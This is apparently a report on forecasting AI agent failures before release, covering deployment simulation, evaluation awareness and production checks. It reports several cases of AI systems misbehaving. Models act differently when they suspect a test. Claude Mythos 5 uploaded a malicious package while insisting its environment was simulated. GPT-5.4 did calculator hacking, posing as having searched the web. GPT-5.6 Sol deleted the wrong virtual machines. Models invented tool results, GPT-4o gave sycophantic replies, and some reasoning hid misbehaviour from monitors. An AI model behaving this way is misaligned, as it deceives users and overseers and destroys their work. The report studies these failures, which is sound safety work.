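Simulated tools usually have fewer faults than real ones. If the simulated flown-status tool never times out or omits a flight, the test misses every failure that those faults would cause. A simulated tool can also cause failures that the airline's database would not. For example, if a language model generates the results and lists one flight for RES123 in the first lookup but two in the second, the inconsistency may lead the agent to make a mistake.

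OpenAI developed deployment simulation to estimate how a new model will behave after release. The method replays the openings of past real conversations and has the new model continue them. This is simple for a chat, because the model only has to write the next reply, but OpenAI found it harder for coding agents. An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and servers that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

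In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate tool results. They started with about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' work with Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. For the simulation, GPT-5.5 took the final turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4, given four aids, wrote the tool results.

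The simulator had access to the original trajectory. If GPT-5.5 made a call that GPT-5.4 had also made, the simulator could return the same result, including any temporary outage. This helps less when the new model makes different calls. The simulator also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where it could run commands and return the results. It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations to see what a given tool's output normally looks like. Finally, it had read-only access to network services, so it could look things up without changing them.

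To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the shared opening of a conversation and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order. They asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the aids help, but weaker evidence that the simulation is faithful. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results, and the researchers had tuned the prompts for both tasks over eight rounds. Another judge might spot differences that GPT-5.4 missed. A simulated result can also look real but be wrong, such as a log showing that a program passed tests it would have failed. The copy of the code reduces that risk because the simulator can run the tests.

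A more direct check is to compare how often the agent misbehaves with simulated and real tools. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 repeat its own turns with simulated tools and found rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in the real runs. The sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, so work that depends heavily on outside systems may be harder to reproduce. For the airline, the equivalent of that code state would be a copy of the bookings database from the start of each conversation.

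### Cues that give the test away

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways, using real ChatGPT conversations and a range of traditional tests. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each finished run as a test or real use. The other two methods used monitors to check the reasoning that the model had written during the run. One monitor looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and the other looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how the model's work was being overseen.

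| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the run as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 62–76% (alignment tests only) | 0.12% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of its false alarms in production came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. On all three measures, deployment simulation came within a factor of 2.6 of production, presumably because people had written the prompts for their own purposes.

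The first row shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but not that the model under test had noticed it was being tested. The second row comes closer to showing this, but it misses anything the model noticed and did not write down.

Some models seem increasingly likely to notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who tracked only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

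Researchers would like to detect from a model's internal activations whether it knows it is being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of interpretability methods that had no access to the symbol's meaning, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The trained model responded mainly to obvious exam-like questions, which should have made prediction easier.

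Some cues that reveal a test come from its surroundings and others from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to remove the first kind. They found that Petri by default often invents suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking results, so they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had Petri's auditor work within them. On ordinary coding tasks, the models they tested could barely tell the resulting runs from real use of Claude Code by the researchers' colleagues. The best model picked out the test in 62% of pairs.

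Even with the improved surroundings, the models recognised the test much more often when the task was to help with AI safety research that they had an opportunity to sabotage. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. More realistic surroundings may therefore do little to disguise a test if the task itself reveals that it is one.

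### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' ability to detect tests, their internal signs of awareness and their sensitivity to safety wording were only weakly correlated. A high detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how biased a test result is.

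The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior comes from experiments that change this awareness while keeping the task the same. One technique is steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* used steering on several open-weight models and measured how often they carried out harmful requests. These are two of the results for scenarios presented as real.

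| Model | Steered away from awareness | Not steered | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

When Qwen3 was less aware of being tested, it complied about twice as often, so an ordinary test might make it look safer than it is. QwQ complied less often, perhaps because complying seems harmless when the scenario seems unreal. Steering may also have side effects, since steering Qwen3 towards awareness slightly raised its compliance instead of lowering it.

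Whether a model complies more or less when it detects a test may depend on what it infers the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that someone was testing its limits.

Awareness of being tested also seems to affect stronger models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often, and its misaligned behaviour increased.

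Other experiments found little effect. Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, inserted remarks about being in a test into open-weight models' reasoning, or removed them, and saw at most small changes in the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1% (the difference between how often a model complies when it thinks it is observed and when it thinks it is not).

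Editing a model's reasoning may be a poor way to test the effect of evaluation awareness, though, if the behaviour doesn't depend on what the model writes. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, used models trained to write code in a different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, a difference in style of 7 percentage points remained in one model and 65 in another. Because these models had been trained to behave differently, the result shows that unverbalized awareness can affect behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

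A model can also overstate its belief that it is in a test. Anthropic investigated a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet because of a configuration error. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, and Anthropic at first accepted that it believed this. But when researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

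In a simulated replication, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. The test could therefore overstate how often they would do so in reality, though it would be unwise to assume this after Mythos 5.

### Why developers still need unrealistic tests

Artificial conversations are still useful even if realistic ones give less biased estimates, because ordinary conversations almost never contain the situations in which the worst failures would happen. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what happens when a new model gets tools or abilities that its predecessor lacked. Although Williams and colleagues have more reason than most to favour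 realistic tests, they conclude that traditional stress tests remain crucial for rare and severe risks.

Souly and colleagues also argue that a model recognising such a test matters less than it seems. A model that becomes suspicious because the task is so unusual would probably be just as suspicious if the task came up in real use, so its behaviour in the test could still be representative. This argument holds only if the task itself causes the suspicion. If a fake-looking tool result causes it, the suspicion will disappear in deployment, and the good behaviour may disappear too.

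Anthropic was not willing to rely on that argument for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its tests included scenarios designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said it was in a test, and Anthropic left out the full results because it did not trust them to represent real extreme situations. Steering might make some tests of this kind usable. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used it to make a test-aware model behave as it did in deployment, but the researchers had trained that model to be test-aware and so knew how it behaved in deployment. Researchers testing an ordinary model would not have that known behaviour to compare with the steered results.

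A failure in an extreme test is usually more informative than a pass. It gives the developer a specific behaviour to investigate, and rerunning the scenario without its most artificial details can show whether the model failed only because it thought the scenario wasn't real. If a model passes a test it recognised, the developer still doesn't know how it would behave if it hadn't recognised the test.

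How much it matters whether an agent suspects a test depends on the failure. An agent that skips the flown-status check because it misread the policy will probably skip it either way, so the airline should focus on realistic customers and booking records. Cues that reveal a test matter much more for an agent that might sabotage its developer's research when it thinks nobody is watching, and even a perfect copy of the tools would not remove the cues that come from the task.

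## Can tests before release predict how often failures occur afterwards?

A failure rate measured before release is a forecast of the rate afterwards, and the developer can check it by taking the same measurement in real use. In June 2026, OpenAI published such a check for deployment simulation, a method that replays the openings of past conversations with a new model. Most of the evidence concerns single replies in ChatGPT, so it may not apply to agents.

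### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps.

1. Draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and drop everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
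4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each behaviour, and count how many replies show it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The sample is uniform, so the count needs no reweighting. If 20 of 100,000 simulated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.

The last step checks the forecast but not the graders. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will do so before and after release, so the two rates will agree. The developer can therefore forecast accurately how often its graders will flag replies even if some of those flags are wrong.

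Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and work done in Codex. GPT-5 graded each reply for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

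The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the release.

### Which way will the rate move?

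Knowing whether a behaviour will become more or less common helps developers decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts from past conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. The prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases across three changes of model.

| Observed change in the rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
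|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation's advantage over the challenging prompts is entirely in the large changes, which matter most. Three of the six large changes that the prompts got wrong were in extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to them, so each comparison was a tie, which the researchers counted as wrong. On the other ten large changes, the simulation had a small lead, with nine right to the prompts' seven. The simulation also covers behaviours for which OpenAI has no set of challenging prompts, and across all 20 behaviours it got 84% of the large changes right.

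Developers can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so they can't use the 92% to judge how far to trust a given forecast. The cases where the simulation forecast a large change are more useful. By the paper's rounded rates, there were 12 of these among the 27, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in ten. Both errors were for GPT-5.2. The simulation forecast large falls in violent content and in help with violent wrongdoing, but the first rate barely moved and the second rose by about a quarter.

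### How close were the rates?

To measure the size of an error, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

$$\text{error}=\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}},\;\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}}\right)$$

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast error was 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If the observed rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. The researchers add half an event to each count before dividing, because a behaviour that never appeared would otherwise make the ratio infinite.

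Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's observed rates.

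Reusing the last model's rates is the obvious alternative, since it costs nothing beyond the monitoring that a developer does anyway. The registered hypothesis was that simulation would beat it. To compare them, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If a behaviour appeared in *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

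and lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The *p*-value was 0.6567, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about two times in three.

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
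|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few behaviours determine the average. The simulation's largest gain was in the first row, where it correctly showed a threefold rise in false claims about tools. That warning would have been useful to anyone planning to give GPT-5.4 tools, and last year's rate could not have provided it. Its loss on fabricated facts was slightly larger, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Because so few categories influence the result, the test could easily have missed a real advantage, so its failure to show one does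 not prove that none exists.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by at least 1.5 times, compared with three of the other nine. Part of this difference follows from how the comparison is set up, because a forecast of no change has an error of at least 1.5 times whenever the rate changes by that much, and a smaller one otherwise.

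Simulation also predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did, with a smaller error in six of nine categories. The strength of that evidence depends on which forecasts one counts.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | *p* against the previous rate | *p* against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before the outcomes were seen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

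After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One had understated the performance of the challenging prompts. The other had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous rate look like a much worse predictor than it was. Correcting the mistakes weakened both results, and Williams and colleagues say that the 0.047 should not count as confirmation. To their credit, they report all three rows. Only the top row would have been available to a developer on the day of release, and it shows no clear advantage over either alternative.

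### Calculator hacking

The least accurate forecast was for a behaviour that OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1. The model would open its browser tool, use it to do arithmetic, and then behave as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model learns behaviour that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted. The answer may well be right, but a user who believes the model searched the web will trust it for the wrong reason.

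The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2. A developer relying on the simulation would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, when the rate had roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

To find out where such errors come from, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo its own replies, starting from real GPT-5.4 conversations. Let *F* be the forecast, made from conversations with GPT-5.2, let *S* be the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and let *P* be the rate in production. Then

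$$\frac{F}{P}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{P}$$

*F* and *S* come from the same model and simulated environment, so any difference between them is due to the conversations. *S* and *P* come from the same model and conversations, so any difference is due to the environment. Because these two errors can partly cancel, a good forecast may be partly luck.

For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the environment alone made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. The researchers suspect that they generated replies with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

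That is fairly good news, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people ask. Later figures suggest the repair helped. When GPT-5.5 redid its own replies in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, although several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, contained no calculator hacking. Given the history of this forecast, it would be sensible to wait for the production figures.

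Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit in step three can find something new. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed the behaviour before release, though they ran it when the model was already in use. It was also an easy case, since calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour they measured in GPT-5.1. They call the evidence limited, and finding the most common failure once does little to show that the audit would find a rarer or subtler one.

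An audit of GPT-5.4 covering about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. Their calculation assumes that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, which nobody has tested directly.

### What can outsiders do without the private data?

Regulators, academics and rival companies can't replay OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from the new replies had a mean error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production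 data. WildChat also correctly indicated which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons; guessing would be right in 50%.

These results are surprisingly good for data as old as WildChat. About two thirds of its conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Yet Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in production, though the models in the original conversations never did. Because WildChat is public, someone outside OpenAI could have caught this behavior.

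An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and OpenAI's graders use that reasoning to judge intent. Without it, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be chance. In a larger comparison by Sheahan and Carroll, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most, to about three times as large, when graders judged whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

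Outsiders therefore gain a rough forecast and a common set of prompts for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 of the WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misaligned behaviour, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri tests extreme situations, while WildChat is full of ordinary ones. Perhaps models prone to ordinary lapses also tend towards serious ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that ordinary lapses may largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case neither ranking is much use for judging high-stakes behaviour. GPT-5.4 may also favour models from its own company, although replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

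WildChat is much less useful for agents. Its forecasts were worst for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. They report raw errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include those six, so the two must be on different scales. One would still expect larger errors for these six, because nobody gave the model tools in the WildChat conversations.

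Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them how accurate their forecasts are. OpenAI could calculate an error of 2.44 only because it had the production rates. No other company appears to have published the equivalent comparison for its own models. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

### How far does this reach agents?

Replaying one reply suits a chatbot, whose errors are in the reply itself, but an airline agent's mistakes often take several turns. Suppose the old agent looked up RES123, checked that nobody had flown, and asked the customer to confirm. The replay starts after the customer wrote "yes", and the new agent correctly cancels the booking. If the new agent tends to skip the check, this replay can't show it, because the old agent's check is already in the record. Starting from the customer's first message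 doesn't necessarily help, since the new agent may reply with a question, which ends the replay before the cancellation.

Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But their main forecasts covered failures such as harassment and invented facts, which can occur in a single reply. The airline would do better to replay whole conversations, although that requires simulating the customer, which has the problems discussed earlier.

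Coding agents are easier in this respect, because a single turn can contain most of a task. OpenAI has replayed its employees' Codex tasks with simulated tools, which provides the only evidence here on agents at work. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates of misaligned behaviour matched "just about, within error bars". This comparison tests the environment (*S*/*P* above) but not the change of model, which is what makes forecasting difficult.

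The GPT-5.6 card contains the closest thing to a tested forecast for agents. OpenAI's monitor grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it wiped three others, possibly destroying unsaved work. Simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This is encouraging, but some of the tasks replayed in the simulation came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI was comparing two measurements from overlapping periods rather than testing a forecast registered in advance.

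By September, OpenAI was using the method to support a claim of improvement. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, each redo the final turn of the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
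| Runs whose reasoning shows awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Flags at level 3 or above fell by 53%. If the flags are independent and chance is the only source of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so some improvement on this measure is nearly certain. Astra more often suspected it was being tested, which might have improved its behaviour, but the reduction was still about 57% in tasks where neither model mentioned being tested.

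The monitor's heavy reliance on the models' written reasoning is a harder problem, because the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals misbehaviour less readily than that of earlier models. The monitor could therefore have missed some misbehaviour that it would have flagged in earlier models. OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning, so missed misbehaviour probably can't explain the whole drop at level 3. It could explain more of the drop at the lower levels, where much of the misbehaviour consists of overstated confidence or claims of success.

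OpenAI describes these results as a signal about risk inside the company, not a direct measure of what customers will see. Customers have different tasks and permissions, and their code is in a different state. A customer-service agent's work differs even more from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The Codex results show that replaying an agent's work is feasible and can rank two models. They do not show that the airline could forecast its rate of unchecked cancellations to within a factor of two.

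Checking forecasts has also proved hard to keep up. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it had changed the simulation so much by the time it had production rates that it judged a fair comparison infeasible. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future system cards. Improving the method makes it harder to test, since every improvement makes the last forecast obsolete. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old graders and running them again after release.

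### Rare failures and new uses

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure with a rate of one in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. If it does appear, it will usually appear only once or twice, which is too few times to tell whether the new model is better or worse than the old one.

This floor is low enough for a chatbot's common failures but may be too high for an agent that can delete data. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol received a confirmed level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/*n* rule, 54,218 tasks without such a flag are consistent with a rate as high as about one in 18,000, or some 55 such actions in a million tasks, even if the monitor would have caught every one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky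 conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but that helps only with risks that appear in the old conversations.

New uses create a different kind of gap, which a larger sample doesn't close. Suppose the airline gives its new agent a tool for paying refunds. Customers rarely asked the old agent for refunds because it would only have told them to telephone, so replaying a million old conversations will rarely test the tool. Once customers learn about it, refund requests may become a tenth of the traffic. Customers may also learn to exploit a weakness like agent B's, and conversations from before the release can't show how many will.

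Changes in what people asked between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 made little difference, at most the factor of 2.5 mentioned above. But the two models were similar products with similar users, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. The WildChat results hint at the effect of a longer gap. Two or three years of change in how people use these models raised the average error only moderately, and the error rose most for behaviours that depend on tools.

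The rate a developer is trying to forecast changes over time, even without a new product. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain some of this. They had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better. An airline replaying January's conversations to forecast July's failures would have to account for the holiday season as well as the new agent.

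## Does testing before release reduce failures in production?

Accurately predicting a failure rate doesn't lower it. If the airline correctly predicts that its new agent will skip the flown-status check in 0.5% of cancellations but releases it unchanged, the agent will still skip the check that often. Testing lowers the failure rate only if it finds a failure that customers would have encountered and somebody fixes it. The fix must also work in conversations unlike the one that failed, without breaking something else.

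Suppose defect *i* spoils a share *q_i* of real conversations, a fix prevents a share *e_i* of those failures, and the fixes together cause new failures in a share *h* of conversations. If no conversation suffers from two defects at once, the failure rate falls by

$$\sum_{i\ \text{fixed}} q_i e_i \;-\; h$$

The number of defects fixed matters much less than how often customers run into them. Suppose the airline's agent handles 100,000 conversations a month and fails in 1,000. Two common defects, both in how it explains refunds, together cause 900 of the failures, and 50 rare defects cause two each. The airline searches for failures using hostile simulated customers and a checker that can't detect a wrong explanation because it reads only tool calls.

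| Defects | Failures a month before | Defects fixed | Failures a month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 common | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 50 rare | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All 52 | 1,000 | 40 | 920 |

The airline's 40 fixes removed 77% of the defects but prevented only 8% of the failures. If the fixes lengthen the agent's instructions, and the added length makes it mishandle one more conversation in 1,000, the new version fails more often than the old one. The fixes may still be worthwhile if the rare failures they prevented were the ones that destroyed bookings.

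Testing lowers the failure rate much more when it finds the common defects. In the program that Butler and Finelli analysed, for example, six fixes removed nearly all the failures. A random sample of 500 of the airline's conversations has a 99% chance of including at least one of the common failures, but the airline would notice it only if its checker also read the messages.

### DoorDash's chatbots

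DoorDash, an American food delivery company, has a support chatbot that looks up orders, offers refunds and hands difficult cases to people. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used simulation to reduce the chatbot's hallucinations, such as misread data and invented policies. Staff had found the problem by reading conversations from early launches. They suspected that the chatbot had trouble following the raw logs of events and tool calls in its context.

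The team turned the failed conversations into test scenarios. Each simulated customer has a personality and a story that a language model extracted from a past transcript, and mock services supply the tool results. A judge model then answers one yes-or-no question about each conversation, in this case whether the chatbot hallucinated. Staff calibrate a judge by labeling a sample of conversations by hand and revising its prompt until it flags most of the real failures and few good conversations.

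The team used this setup to test dozens of ways to condense the logs into a short structured summary. Some versions left out details the chatbot needed, and others were too cluttered. The system could run more than 200 simulated conversations in under five minutes, which cut each round of changes from days to hours. Hallucinations in simulation eventually fell by 90%, and Warne and colleagues report that this result "carried over into production".

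The fall in simulation is believable, but the claim about production is hard to assess. DoorDash publishes no hallucination rate for real customers before or after the change, no result from the A/B test it normally runs on a release, and no accuracy figures for the judge. The scenarios came from conversations that had already failed. If they represent only half of the hallucinations customers encounter, a 90% fall in those would be a 45% fall overall. DoorDash also monitors live conversations with the same evaluations it uses in simulation, so a version that hallucinated in ways the judge misses would score well in both simulation and production.

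People found this failure by reading real conversations, so the case is better evidence that simulation speeds up repairs than that it finds failures. It also lacks a comparison with a team that attempted the same redesign without a simulator, which might have reached the same result more slowly.

DoorDash later published one rate from production, the share of conversations about order status that its support chatbot passed to a human. *Inside DoorDash’s one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) reports a rate of 46% in 302 simulated conversations and 44% in 175 real ones. With samples this small, the true simulated rate could be anywhere from about seven points below the real one to 11 points above it. The match is encouraging, but the rate doesn't measure how often the chatbot makes a mistake.

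The best evidence that testing before release prevents failures comes from a separate shopping agent, Ask DoorDash. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes replacing the agent's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the faster Gemini 3.5 Flash. Quality scores in simulation dropped sharply. The new model sometimes passed a search query as a structured object where the tool required plain text, and it needed explicit instructions for things Sonnet had done without them, such as using a store's exact name. After the team corrected the inputs in code and rewrote parts of the prompt, the scores matched Sonnet's. In live use, latency fell by 35% and the quality measures did not get worse.

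Nobody released the unrepaired version to compare, but it would very likely have failed in production too, because a tool that can't read a query in simulation won't be able to read it in production.

Other results in the same post are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues say their evaluation system helped raise the agent's quality score by eight points before its nationwide launch and cut errors nearly in half, but this is a before-and-after comparison from a period when the agent was changing in many ways. They also worked to stop the agent from mentioning tool names and other software jargon to shoppers. Their fix reduced such mentions by 11% in simulation. Monitoring then showed a "step-change improvement" among real users, but they give no figure for it. They had found the problem by scoring live sessions daily, so some customers had already seen it.

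### Releases that passed their tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT was a chatbot rather than an agent working through a long task, but OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about why the company's tests failed to catch the problem.

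The offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results, and it decided to release the update. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began reversing it three days later.

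A search that scored replies for sycophancy would probably have found the problem quickly, because the behaviour was widespread. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The company has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results look good.

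Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. Anthropic's report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline to three changes that got past the company's tests for different reasons.

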